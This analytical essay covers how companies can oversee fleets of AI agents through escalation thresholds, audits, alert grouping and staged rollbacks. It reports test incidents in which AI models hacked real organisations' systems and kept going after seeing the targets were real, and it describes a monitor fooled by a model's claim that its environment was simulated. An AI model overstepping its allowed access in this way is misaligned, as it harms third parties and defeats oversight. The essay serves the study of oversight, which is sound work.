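The platforms changed their thresholds by hand during a crisis. *Operating Imperfect AI* works out how a company could adjust a threshold continuously. An AI system gives each task a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. Tasks at or above the threshold go to a reviewer, and the AI system handles the rest alone. The best threshold depends on the state of the system, which consists of *q*, the number of tasks waiting or under review, and θ, the AI system's current reliability. Reliability switches at random between a normal condition and one or more degraded ones.

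The company should escalate a task when

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta) \;\ge\; c_h + \big[V(q+1,\theta) - V(q,\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the expected cost of an error if the AI system decides alone. On the right, *c*ₕ is the direct cost of a review, and *V* is the total future cost the company expects from a given state. The difference in brackets is therefore the future cost of adding one more task to the queue, which economists call the shadow price of capacity.

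The shadow price rises with the backlog. An extra task causes almost no delay when reviewers are idle, but when many tasks are waiting, it keeps the team busy for longer and delays everything that arrives in the meantime. The threshold must rise too, so that only riskier tasks reach a person and the queue grows more slowly. Unlike the unplanned loss of care among overloaded reviewers, raising the threshold lets the company choose which tasks go without review.

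In the paper's worked example, a review costs 2, and the expected cost of an error is 50*s*² in normal conditions and 100*s*² in degraded ones. The table applies the rule to three illustrative shadow prices.

| Shadow price | Threshold, AI normal | Tasks reviewed | Threshold, AI degraded | Tasks reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 17% | 0.32 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.63 | 3% | 0.45 | 17% |

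### When the AI gets worse as the queue grows

At any given shadow price, people should review more tasks when the AI system is degraded. But a common cause can degrade the system and fill the queue at the same time. Suppose the AI system is normal and the shadow price is 8, so people review 17% of tasks. A fault then doubles the expected harm from each unreviewed task and raises the shadow price to 18. The best threshold stays at 0.45, and people still review 17% of tasks. If the shadow price rises further, people should review fewer tasks than they did before the fault.

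*Operating Imperfect AI* proves that the threshold falls when reliability drops, provided that the added cost of errors outweighs the added cost of congestion for every task and every queue length. In the paper's example, a fault adds nothing to the cost of a task with a risk score of 0, so the condition holds only if the fault never raises the shadow price. The threshold still fell in the paper's calculations, so the condition is stricter than necessary. In an overload as large as the shock of 500, though, it is unclear which of the two added costs would be larger.

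The rule also requires the company to know immediately when reliability drops. Anthropic took more than a week to trace the faulty March 2026 update to its coding agent. If a company adjusts its threshold to the backlog without knowing about such a fault, it will respond to a surge in escalations by reviewing less of what the faulty fleet does.

The paper's simulation is weak evidence about how much a moving threshold reduces cost. It reports a cost of 58.37 for a fixed threshold and 26.05 for the best moving one, which is 55% lower. But the fixed threshold had an average queue of only 0.22 tasks, so it apparently sent fewer than 3% of tasks to reviewers. By the paper's formulas, a fixed threshold of 0.30 would have a cost of about 23, lower than that of the best moving threshold. The simulated faults also last only five minutes on average, and a queue can absorb extra work for that long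 much more easily than for the hours or weeks that the paper says repairing a model can take.

The paper's other main result is a limit on what any threshold can achieve. For each level of reliability, a company can work out how many tasks people must review to keep the risk from errors acceptable. If this workload's long-run average exceeds what the team can finish, either the queue grows without limit or some tasks that need review go without it. The company can solve this only by adding staff or reducing the number of tasks.

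A team that stays below the limit can still fall far behind when a common cause affects many agents, because the limit uses an average. Suppose the 10,000 agents need 100 reviews an hour normally and 1,000 during a fault, and faults are present 1% of the time. The average is 109 an hour, well below the 160 that 16 reviewers can finish. But a five-hour fault would add 4,200 escalations to the queue, and the team would need another 70 hours to clear them.

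### Choosing which posts to review

Lykouris and Weng also adjust review to congestion, but they measure congestion separately for each type of post. Their rule calculates the platform's expected loss if nobody reviews the post. This is the smaller of two expected losses, from wrongly leaving the post up and from wrongly removing it, added up over the time people are likely to view it. The platform sends the post to review if this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

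This rule differs from the usual pair of thresholds in how it treats uncertainty. A post with a score near the middle may belong to a type that nearly always turns out to be only mildly harmful or mildly useful, so reviewing it gains little. Another type may look safe on average but include a few very harmful posts, and reviewers' time is better spent on that type. Because the rule counts only similar posts, a flood of one type makes it harder for posts of that type, but not others, to reach a reviewer. In a fleet of agents, this would prevent escalations caused by one faulty update from shutting out unrelated requests.

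Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation in which the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two, with 1,000 periods at two for every 4,000 at nine. Even nine reviewers could not review every post. The rule's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark in which reviews happen immediately but staff are still limited. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that used the correct arrival rates and number of reviewers at every moment but ignored the backlog.

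The software also learns from human reviews, and a rule that considers only the current post can neglect that benefit. In another simulation, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but a different type always seemed more urgent. Under a rule that ignored learning, reviewers saw none of the harmful type in 100,000 periods, so the software never learned to remove it. Lykouris and Weng fix this by giving priority to one post at a time from a type that the software can't yet classify confidently.

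Both models assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so their formulas overstate what a review by a tired person is worth.

### What carries over to agents

A company that runs agents could use the same basic method by raising the escalation threshold as the queue grows, adjusting it separately for each type of request, and returning it to normal on a set date. However, the company can rely on correcting mistakes later only while the action can still be reversed.

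A harmful post does damage for as long as people can see it. If views come at a steady rate and a moderator removes the post a tenth of the way through its expected life, the platform avoids 90% of the harm. But a payment to a fraudster or the deletion of a database usually does all its damage at once, so a review an hour later may prevent none of it. This strengthens the case for blocking hard-to-undo actions during a surge until a person has reviewed them, much as YouTube removed doubtful videos first and reinstated some on appeal.

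Agents also lack a good equivalent of the appeal. A person whose video disappears usually notices and has a reason to complain. When an automated check wrongly approves an agent's action, the mistake may go unnoticed until the damage appears. The company therefore has to look for these mistakes itself by having reviewers examine a random sample of the actions the check approved.

The sample can be small if the fault is widespread. Suppose 16 reviewers spend 5% of their time checking the sample, which is enough for eight actions an hour in total, and a faulty update has made half of all approved actions harmful. If the reviewers recognised every harmful action, they would almost certainly find the problem within an hour. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of missing the problem would be 43% after one hour and 8% after three.

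## Shared failures that no agent reports

Companies need to sample approved actions because silent failures produce no escalations, however much harm they do. Suppose a faulty update makes the 10,000 agents enter wrong quantities in half their orders, and neither the agents nor the automated checks notice. The 16 reviewers still get about 100 escalations an hour and are still idle for more than a third of the time, so a manager who watched only the queue would not notice the failure either.

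A large silent failure requires many agents to be confidently wrong at the same time, and the checks on them to miss those errors. Researchers have measured how often language models fail in these ways, but mostly in tests, not in working fleets.

### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent that asks for help when unsure will ask during a failure only if it has some sense that it is failing. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model examined the work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

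| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Given one of each, the models rated the successful attempt higher between 51% and 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A company that lowered its escalation threshold would therefore get many more requests from agents like these, but only slightly more about work that was failing. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, two of the models usually gave lower estimates as they progressed, but the drop was about as large on tasks they completed as on tasks they failed.

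Before any work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models succeed more often, which leaves less room for overconfidence. But overconfidence also occurs outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks.

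### How often models make the same mistake

Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistake when they get the same input. Two studies from 2025 found that different models often make the same mistakes too. If overconfident agents made unrelated mistakes, unreported errors would instead occur at a low, steady rate.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the wrong answers matched. On Helm the answers matched 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging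 Face, where most questions have ten options, the answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

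Matching wrong answers show how alike two models' mistakes are, but not how often both models are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for accuracy with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Here *c* is the rate at which two models agree, and the expected rate is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. The measure, κ, is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. The full version also uses the probability that each model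 assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. In a separate test, nine models judged answers from 39 others, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy.

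Multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for an agent's work, because an early difference in that work can send two agents down separate paths. More recent tests ask models to judge text, which is closer to what an automated checker does. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By the formula for correlated opinions, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

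The newest figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company did.

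### Programs that people wrote separately

Shared mistakes are much older than language models. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about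 ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson did not blame unclear instructions, since an earlier project had already tested the instructions. For example, some students made the same geometry error by forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed the experiment.

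*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents, using the same specification and the same number of tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

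The agents' failures look less correlated than the students', but one very poor program accounts for most of the 115 joint failures predicted under independence. Among the 17 Rust programs, about 5 joint failures were predicted and 419 occurred. The most common mistake was again in geometry. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller.

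Voting among groups of three agent-written programs still reduced failures, to an average of 131 inputs in a million, compared with 387 for single programs. The benefit is smaller when one model writes every version, which is closer to the situation in most fleets. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow when the programs came from different models, and about a quarter when they came from a single model. Changing the style of the instructions barely changed which tests the programs failed, so a company probably can't make copies of one model fail independently by rewording their instructions.

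### A checker that misses what the agent misses

The automated checker that decides which actions reach a reviewer is often another language model. Suppose the agents make 1,000 errors a day and the checker misses 10% of errors on average. If its misses are independent of the agents' errors, 900 errors go to reviewers and 100 take effect without review. But if the checker misses 60% of these particular agents' errors, 600 take effect without review, six times as many.

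The reviewers then receive 400 errors instead of 900. Their workload from errors falls by more than half while the harm increases sixfold, so a company that bases staffing on queue length might cut the team.

Even if the 10% figure comes from a careful test, it may not apply to a company's own agents. Companies often test a checker on a fixed set of examples, which may include errors from many sources. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models report bad actions less often when the conversation presents those actions as their own, so tests on fixed examples can make a checker look better than it is in use. A company needs to know what share of its own agents' errors the checker misses, and reviewing a random sample of approved actions can help it estimate that share.

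Measured correlations make the 60% plausible. If two models each err with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that the second errs when the first has erred is

$$P(\text{second errs} \mid \text{first errs}) = p + \rho(1-p).$$

The three models that Hossain and colleagues tested erred about 8% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model erred, the chance that another also erred was therefore about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). This is only a rough guide, because the models were choosing the better of two responses, which is easier than supervising an agent.

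In the programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, one agent judged another's work, which is closer to real supervision. The judging agents gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of being correct. When they were instructed to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the new instructions lowered the estimates for correct and failed attempts about equally, so they did not help it tell the two apart.

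A more capable model is not necessarily better at checking its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. The models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while working. The Qwen3 family, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers. If so, most of the remaining errors are ones that the model cannot recognise, and it will miss them again on a second look.

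A checker can instead use evidence that the agent's reasoning did not produce. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines panels of models that judge factual claims without access to sources and may all accept the same false claim. It identifies approvals where this risk is high and sends those claims to be checked against sources. A checker for a purchasing agent could compare each order with stock records instead of judging whether the order looks reasonable. This would catch quantities that a faulty update had corrupted, unless the update had also corrupted the records.

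### Finding a shared fault by random audit

There is a good reply to much of this worry, which is that correlation also makes widespread faults easy to find. If 5% of completed actions share a visible fault, a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

The sample needed for a 95% chance of catching a fault is about 3 divided by the share of actions that have it. This number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so a fault in 5% of actions takes about 60 checks whether there are 10,000 agents or a million. At six minutes each, 60 checks take six hours, far less than a surge of escalations would require.

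Independent errors are harder to find and fix this way. Suppose the same 5% error rate came from 50 unrelated faults, each affecting 0.1% of actions. The sample would still probably include a bad action, but fixing its cause would remove only a fiftieth of the errors, and any particular fault would have only a 6% chance of appearing in the sample. When a single fault causes all the errors, finding it once can lead to a fix for the whole fleet.

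An audit is much less effective if the fault appears only under rare conditions. The circle error in the agents' programs affected about 419 inputs in a million. A program with that error has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and an audit would need a sample of about 7,100 to have a 95% chance of including a failure. A rare condition can still affect the whole fleet on one day. If all the agents mishandle 29 February, no sample of work from 28 February will show it. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures were more alike on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Companies can deliberately test unusual inputs, but only the ones someone has thought of.

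A sample reveals a fault only if the auditor recognises it. If auditors caught just 13.6% of the faulty actions they saw, the rate at which developers in Anthropic's test refused dangerous commands, a sample of 60 would have about a 34% chance of revealing the fault instead of 95%. A larger sample can make up for inattentive auditors, but not for auditors who share the agents' misunderstanding. Four of the 27 students in Knight and Leveson's experiment assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. An auditor who made the same assumption would approve the faulty code every time.

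The agents keep working while reviewers look for a fault. If a fault affects 5% of actions and the 16 reviewers together check eight completed actions an hour, they will take an average of two and a half hours to reach the first faulty one. If each of the 10,000 agents completes ten actions an hour, the fleet will have completed about 12,500 faulty actions by then. This may be acceptable for invoices that staff can correct next week, but not for payments that nobody can recover.

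### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs, and one outside partner had built all the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

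The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found the other three in July, when it reviewed its past tests because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Until that review, neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

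No agent's warning led to the discovery. In the January incident, the model was unable to abort its task and carried on, so agents also need a working way to stop that alerts a person. In another incident, four separate runs of one model attacked the same real company because it shared a name with the fictional target. In each run, the model recognised at some point that the company's systems were real, but this never made it stop. The runs did not communicate, so their shared model and test environment probably caused the common failure.

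Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. A small random audit would almost certainly have missed all six. A sample of 60 runs would have had about a 0.3% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would have required a sample of about 55,000.

Anthropic searched its records with software instead. The first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search covered 481 million records and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but a Claude model that reviews other Claude models may share some of their errors. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, one kind that reads a model's reasoning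 would have missed the most serious case, because the monitor too was persuaded by the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Other monitors would have caught it.

The incidents are an imperfect guide to working fleets because Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests. The models also responded differently to the open connection, and one stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. But the connection would have been much easier to find than the harm it led to. Someone could have tried to open a web page from inside each test environment before the tests began, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking for internet access in advance would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

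## Answering many escalations with one decision

The strongest argument against hiring enough reviewers for a full surge is that one diagnosis may be enough for many escalations, just as an audit that finds a shared fault once can lead to a fix for the whole fleet. If one faulty update makes 500 agents escalate, reviewers who handle the requests separately will make the same diagnosis 500 times.

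At six minutes each, 500 reviews take 50 hours of work. The full team of 16 reviewers would need more than eight hours to work through the queue, and finishing all the reviews within 15 minutes would require about 210 people. If 4 of the reviewers instead look for the shared cause, the other 12 can answer ordinary escalations, which then wait 81 seconds on average. If the four find the cause in an hour and software sends their answer to all 500 agents, the surge takes four hours of work and ends after about an hour.

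### From a surge to a shared answer

Cloud companies already work this way when their services fail. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. For a fleet of agents, detection can start with a count of escalations. The 10,000 agents together send an average of 10 escalations every six minutes. If an alert goes off whenever 20 or more arrive in six minutes, chance alone will trigger it about six times a week. With a threshold of 25, false alerts fall to about four a year.

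A sudden batch of 500 escalations exceeds either limit immediately. If a fault spreads the same 500 over ten hours, it adds only five every six minutes, and the count could stay below the limit of 25 for most of that time. An hourly count would reveal the fault sooner, because about 150 escalations would arrive instead of the usual 100. A company therefore needs to count escalations over both a short period and a longer one.

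Software then groups the requests that probably share a cause. Similar wording is a poor guide to a shared cause, because one fault can produce very different symptoms. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, describe a failure in which low voltage in a storage drive led to alerts about blocked disk operations, an unhealthy storage cluster and lost database connections. Their software separates alerts by region and looks for pairs that tend to occur close together in time. It sends only the uncertain pairs to a language model, along with the engineers' written instructions for each alert.

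A map of the dependencies between services also helps link related incidents. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) uses one that covers 610 Microsoft services and more than 5,500 connections between them. The closest parallel to escalations is support tickets from many customers about the same outage. *A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) describes software that first links the cloud's own alerts to one another and then links each ticket to those alerts. A company could similarly link each escalation to the model version, cloud region and tools that the agent was using.

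One person, the incident lead, takes responsibility for the group. *ARGUS* (2026) presents an AI agent that removes duplicate alerts and writes the on-call engineer a short brief with the likely cause, the evidence and suggested fixes. The agent labels each piece of evidence with its source, so the engineer can check the diagnosis before acting on it.

The lead may let the agents proceed, stop them, hold them while the investigation continues, or reverse an update. Software applies the decision to the whole group, much as Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Reviewers then check a random sample of the results. The sample should include results from some agents outside the group, because the grouping may have missed agents with the same fault.

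### Alert storms in cloud services

The best evidence for grouping escalations comes from "alert storms", in which a failure in a cloud service sets off far more alerts than engineers can read. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined more than 200 systems at a large internet company. More than 70% of them produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day even when nothing had failed.

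*SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe alert storm at Alibaba Cloud. Half the cables connecting one of its data centres to the internet failed, and more than 10,000 alerts arrived within minutes. Staff saw data going missing at several network devices, assumed the devices were faulty and isolated them, which did not help. They then suspected that the damaged cables were losing data, but the real problem was congestion on the cables that still worked. An alert about congestion had arrived at the start, but nobody noticed it among the others, and recovery took several hours.

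Alibaba's grouping software, SkyNet, combines alerts that are close together in time and place and ranks the groups by their effect on customers. After Alibaba introduced it, the median time to contain a failure fell from 736 to 147 seconds, and the longest time fell from almost four hours to 32 minutes. When another entrance cable broke, recovery took a few minutes. These are before-and-after comparisons based on roughly ten failures, so easier failures or more experienced staff could explain part of the improvement.

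SkyNet counts how many types of alert a place produces and ignores repeats of the same type. When Yang and colleagues counted the same type separately at each location, the share of false alarms rose from under 20% to 70%, partly because a single broken sensor can send hundreds of identical alerts. A fleet could have the same problem if an automated check broke and began to escalate harmless actions.

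Finding the cause within a group is harder than forming the group. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) studied 136 deliberately created faults. The faulty component was on the list of suspects 99% of the time, but it looked the most abnormal only 8% of the time. Some healthy components looked abnormal almost constantly. The order in which alerts arrive can also mislead. In one failure at Alibaba, the message that identified the broken hardware came several minutes after the first alerts.

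### Alarm suppression in control rooms

Control rooms use a simpler method, alarm flood suppression, that needs no diagnosis. It temporarily hides the alarms that staff would expect after a known event such as a shutdown (US National Institutes of Health, 2022). How well it works depends on whether engineers foresaw the event.

EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from the power industry's research institute, tested four kinds of suppression on alarm records from simulators of three nuclear plants. Suppression removed 85–91% of the alarm messages when operators shut the reactor down by hand, but only 22–29% when a plant lost its outside power supply. The engineers had written rules for reactor shutdowns and emergency cooling but none for electrical failures. At one plant, operators would have seen about 8 messages instead of 90 in the shutdown, and about 230 instead of 327 in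 the power failure. A fleet that relies on prepared rules would likewise get the least help with unexpected events. Alibaba's grouping by time and place needs no such rules, and it helped staff recover within 15 minutes from an unprecedented loss of every link into a data centre.

Suppression can also hide something important. An earlier system that EPRI describes tried to keep the alarm list to one screen. Operators judged that about 30% of the alarms it hid should have stayed visible, and it sometimes hid an alarm from a second, unrelated fault. Reviewers of agents could similarly miss an urgent request if it arrives during a surge and software adds it to the wrong group. The operators wanted hidden alarms to remain available on a separate screen, which would be a sensible rule for grouped escalations too.

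Reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily improve operators' performance. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), six two-person crews ran a simulated plant with the usual alarms, about half as many, and about a quarter as many. The crews preferred the largest reduction, but their measured performance hardly changed. They all handled the faults well in every condition, partly because they could get information from other displays. According to *Chemical Processing*, many attempts at alarm suppression in industry have been costly and not very effective.

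These results are less discouraging for fleets than they look, because reducing the number of separate decisions saves reviewers time even if it doesn't improve their judgement. A control-room operator can ignore 200 alarms and deal with the plant, but each of the 500 agents waits until someone answers it.

### Wrong groups, slow diagnoses and separate repairs

Grouping software makes a worse mistake when it merges unrelated requests than when it splits a shared fault into several groups. Merging gives some agents an answer to the wrong question, while splitting means the company makes a few extra decisions. For example, when attackers flooded five Alibaba locations at once, SkyNet reported five incidents, and staff still blocked the traffic at all five quickly.

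Kuang and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.901 to 0.930 for the software. F1 combines the share of the software's groupings that are correct with the share of true connections it finds. If those two shares are equal, 7–10% of the groupings are wrong. At that rate, a group of 500 escalations would contain 35 to 50 that did not belong. A company can reduce the harm by keeping groups narrow and sending any request with unusual features to a reviewer.

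The cause may also stay unknown for hours or much longer, as it did in Wuhan. Suppose the four reviewers in the example investigate for three hours and find nothing. The other 12 will have cleared only about 60 of the waiting requests by then, and the backlog will last about two hours longer than if nobody had investigated. If the four had found the cause after three hours, the backlog would have cleared more than five hours sooner than with no investigation. When the only goal is to clear the backlog sooner, investigating is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 28%.

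A company can often act before it knows the cause. It can reverse the latest update, or tell all 500 agents to hold any action that is hard to undo. Alibaba's staff relieved the congestion by moving services elsewhere, without first repairing the cables. But if the common cause is something like a storm or a power cut, there is no update to reverse.

Even after a correct diagnosis, each agent may need a separate repair, as did many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed. If 100 of the 500 agents had left half-finished orders, the 16 reviewers would need about another hour and a half to fix them. The number of tow trucks may limit how quickly stranded cars can be cleared. The argument for one decision is therefore strongest for software agents whose work has not yet taken effect.

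### How a shared decision concentrates error

Suppose that any decision has a 2% chance of being wrong. If reviewers make 500 separate decisions and their errors are independent, the expected number of errors is 500 × 0.02, or 10. One shared decision has the same expected number, because it causes no errors 98% of the time and 500 errors 2% of the time. The standard deviations are very different:

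$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 3.1, \qquad 500 \times \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 70.$$

This difference matters most when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A company may be able to absorb ten bad purchase orders but not 500 on the same day. The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of a shared decision, because errors in separate reviews of the same fault are unlikely to be independent.

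The company can also try the decision on a few agents first. Suppose it applies the decision to 20 agents and checks the results, and that if the decision is wrong, it notices 90% of the time.

| Method | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of 500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 independent decisions | 10 | 3 | Practically none |
| One shared decision | 10 | 70 | 2% |
| One shared decision, tried on 20 agents first | 1.4 | 22 | 0.2% |

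The trial helps only if it reveals a wrong answer quickly. An error rate of 2% is also not a safe assumption when software makes the diagnosis. The system that Yu, Mai and colleagues tested was right 90.5% of the time, and at that rate a shared answer applied without a trial would cause about 48 errors on average. Engineers accepted only 32% of the changes the same system proposed to 1,174 alert rules. Some of the rejected changes may have been sound, but the figures support having a person approve any decision that affects hundreds of agents.

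### Staged updates with rollback

A company can also limit how many agents one cause can affect. In a staged update, it changes a small part of the fleet first and continues only if it sees no problems there. Otherwise, software restores the old version, a step called a rollback.

Suppose an update would make 500 of the company's 10,000 agents, or 5%, escalate. If the company first sends it to 500 agents, they will produce about 30 escalations in the next hour instead of their usual 5. A rule that rolls back the update at 15 escalations would catch this fault almost every time and would reverse only about one in 4,400 harmless updates. A first stage of 100 agents would expose fewer agents to the fault but make it harder to detect. The company would expect about 6 escalations instead of 1, and a rule that rolls back at 5 would miss the fault 29% of the time.

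Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, began releasing changes to its settings in stages after two large outages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the network failed for about 2 hours 10 minutes on 18 November 2025, and on 5 December it failed for 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The company already released new software in stages, but InfoQ (2026) explains that changes to settings reached hundreds of data centres within seconds. Those changes now also go through gradual release, health checks and automatic rollback. *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that the work is finished and that Cloudflare believes the new measures would have prevented both outages.

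Releasing changes in stages delays urgent security fixes. Cloudflare had meant the faulty changes to improve security or bot detection. A company that staged every change over two days would leave most of its agents exposed to a known attack for that long.

Staging fails when the fault does not appear during the trial. Anthropic's March 2026 bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour first stage would have missed nearly all of it. Staging also failed to prevent Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025, which ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, attributes to an invalid automated update. According to Google's incident report, engineers had released the faulty code region by region, but it did nothing harmful until a later change to policy data activated it, and that data spread around the world within seconds. A rule based on escalations would also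 pass an update that made agents fail silently.

### Limits on agents per region or service

A company can cap the number of agents that depend on one cloud region, database or city district, based on how many simultaneous escalations its reviewers can handle. In the example, 16 reviewers can start on 33 simultaneous escalations within ten minutes. If a failure of some service would make 5% of its agents escalate, at most 660 agents should share that service (33 / 0.05), and the fleet of 10,000 would need 16 separate copies of it. If the failure would make every agent escalate, the cap would be 33 agents, and few companies could afford the number of copies required.

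Copies cost money, and each needs its own spare capacity. Limiting a robotaxi fleet also means fewer rides. Waymo temporarily reduced its fleet before the November 2026 storm, so fewer cars could be stranded, but each remaining car faced the same flooded streets.

Limits fail when the separate parts share a dependency that nobody accounted for. Cloudflare's data centres were in hundreds of places but took their settings from one system. Agents in 16 regions may likewise use the same login service or model provider. A company can find some of these dependencies by switching off one service at a time in a test. Moving agents out of a failed region can also overload the region that receives them, so a cap has to stay in force during the emergency, when staff will be most tempted to lift it.

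### Different models in different parts of the fleet

If half the agents run on one model and half on another, a fault in either model affects only half the fleet. Suppose the two models have serious faults equally often, and the faults are unrelated. The company then gets two surges of 250 escalations at different times instead of one surge of 500. Each takes the 16 reviewers about four hours to clear, so the total time with a backlog is nearly the same. But agents spend about half as much total time waiting, because each queue is shorter.

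Running two models has less benefit when one decision can settle a whole surge, because two faults then require two diagnoses. The company also has to test every instruction and tool with both models, and it may have to accept a weaker model for half its work. Its engineers will see each model's rare faults less often, so those faults will be harder to recognise.

Engineers have long used this kind of diversity where failure could do serious harm. The Space Shuttle carried four computers that ran the same flight software and a fifth that ran software written by a different team. The fifth was a backup, whereas a second model in a fleet would share the ordinary work.

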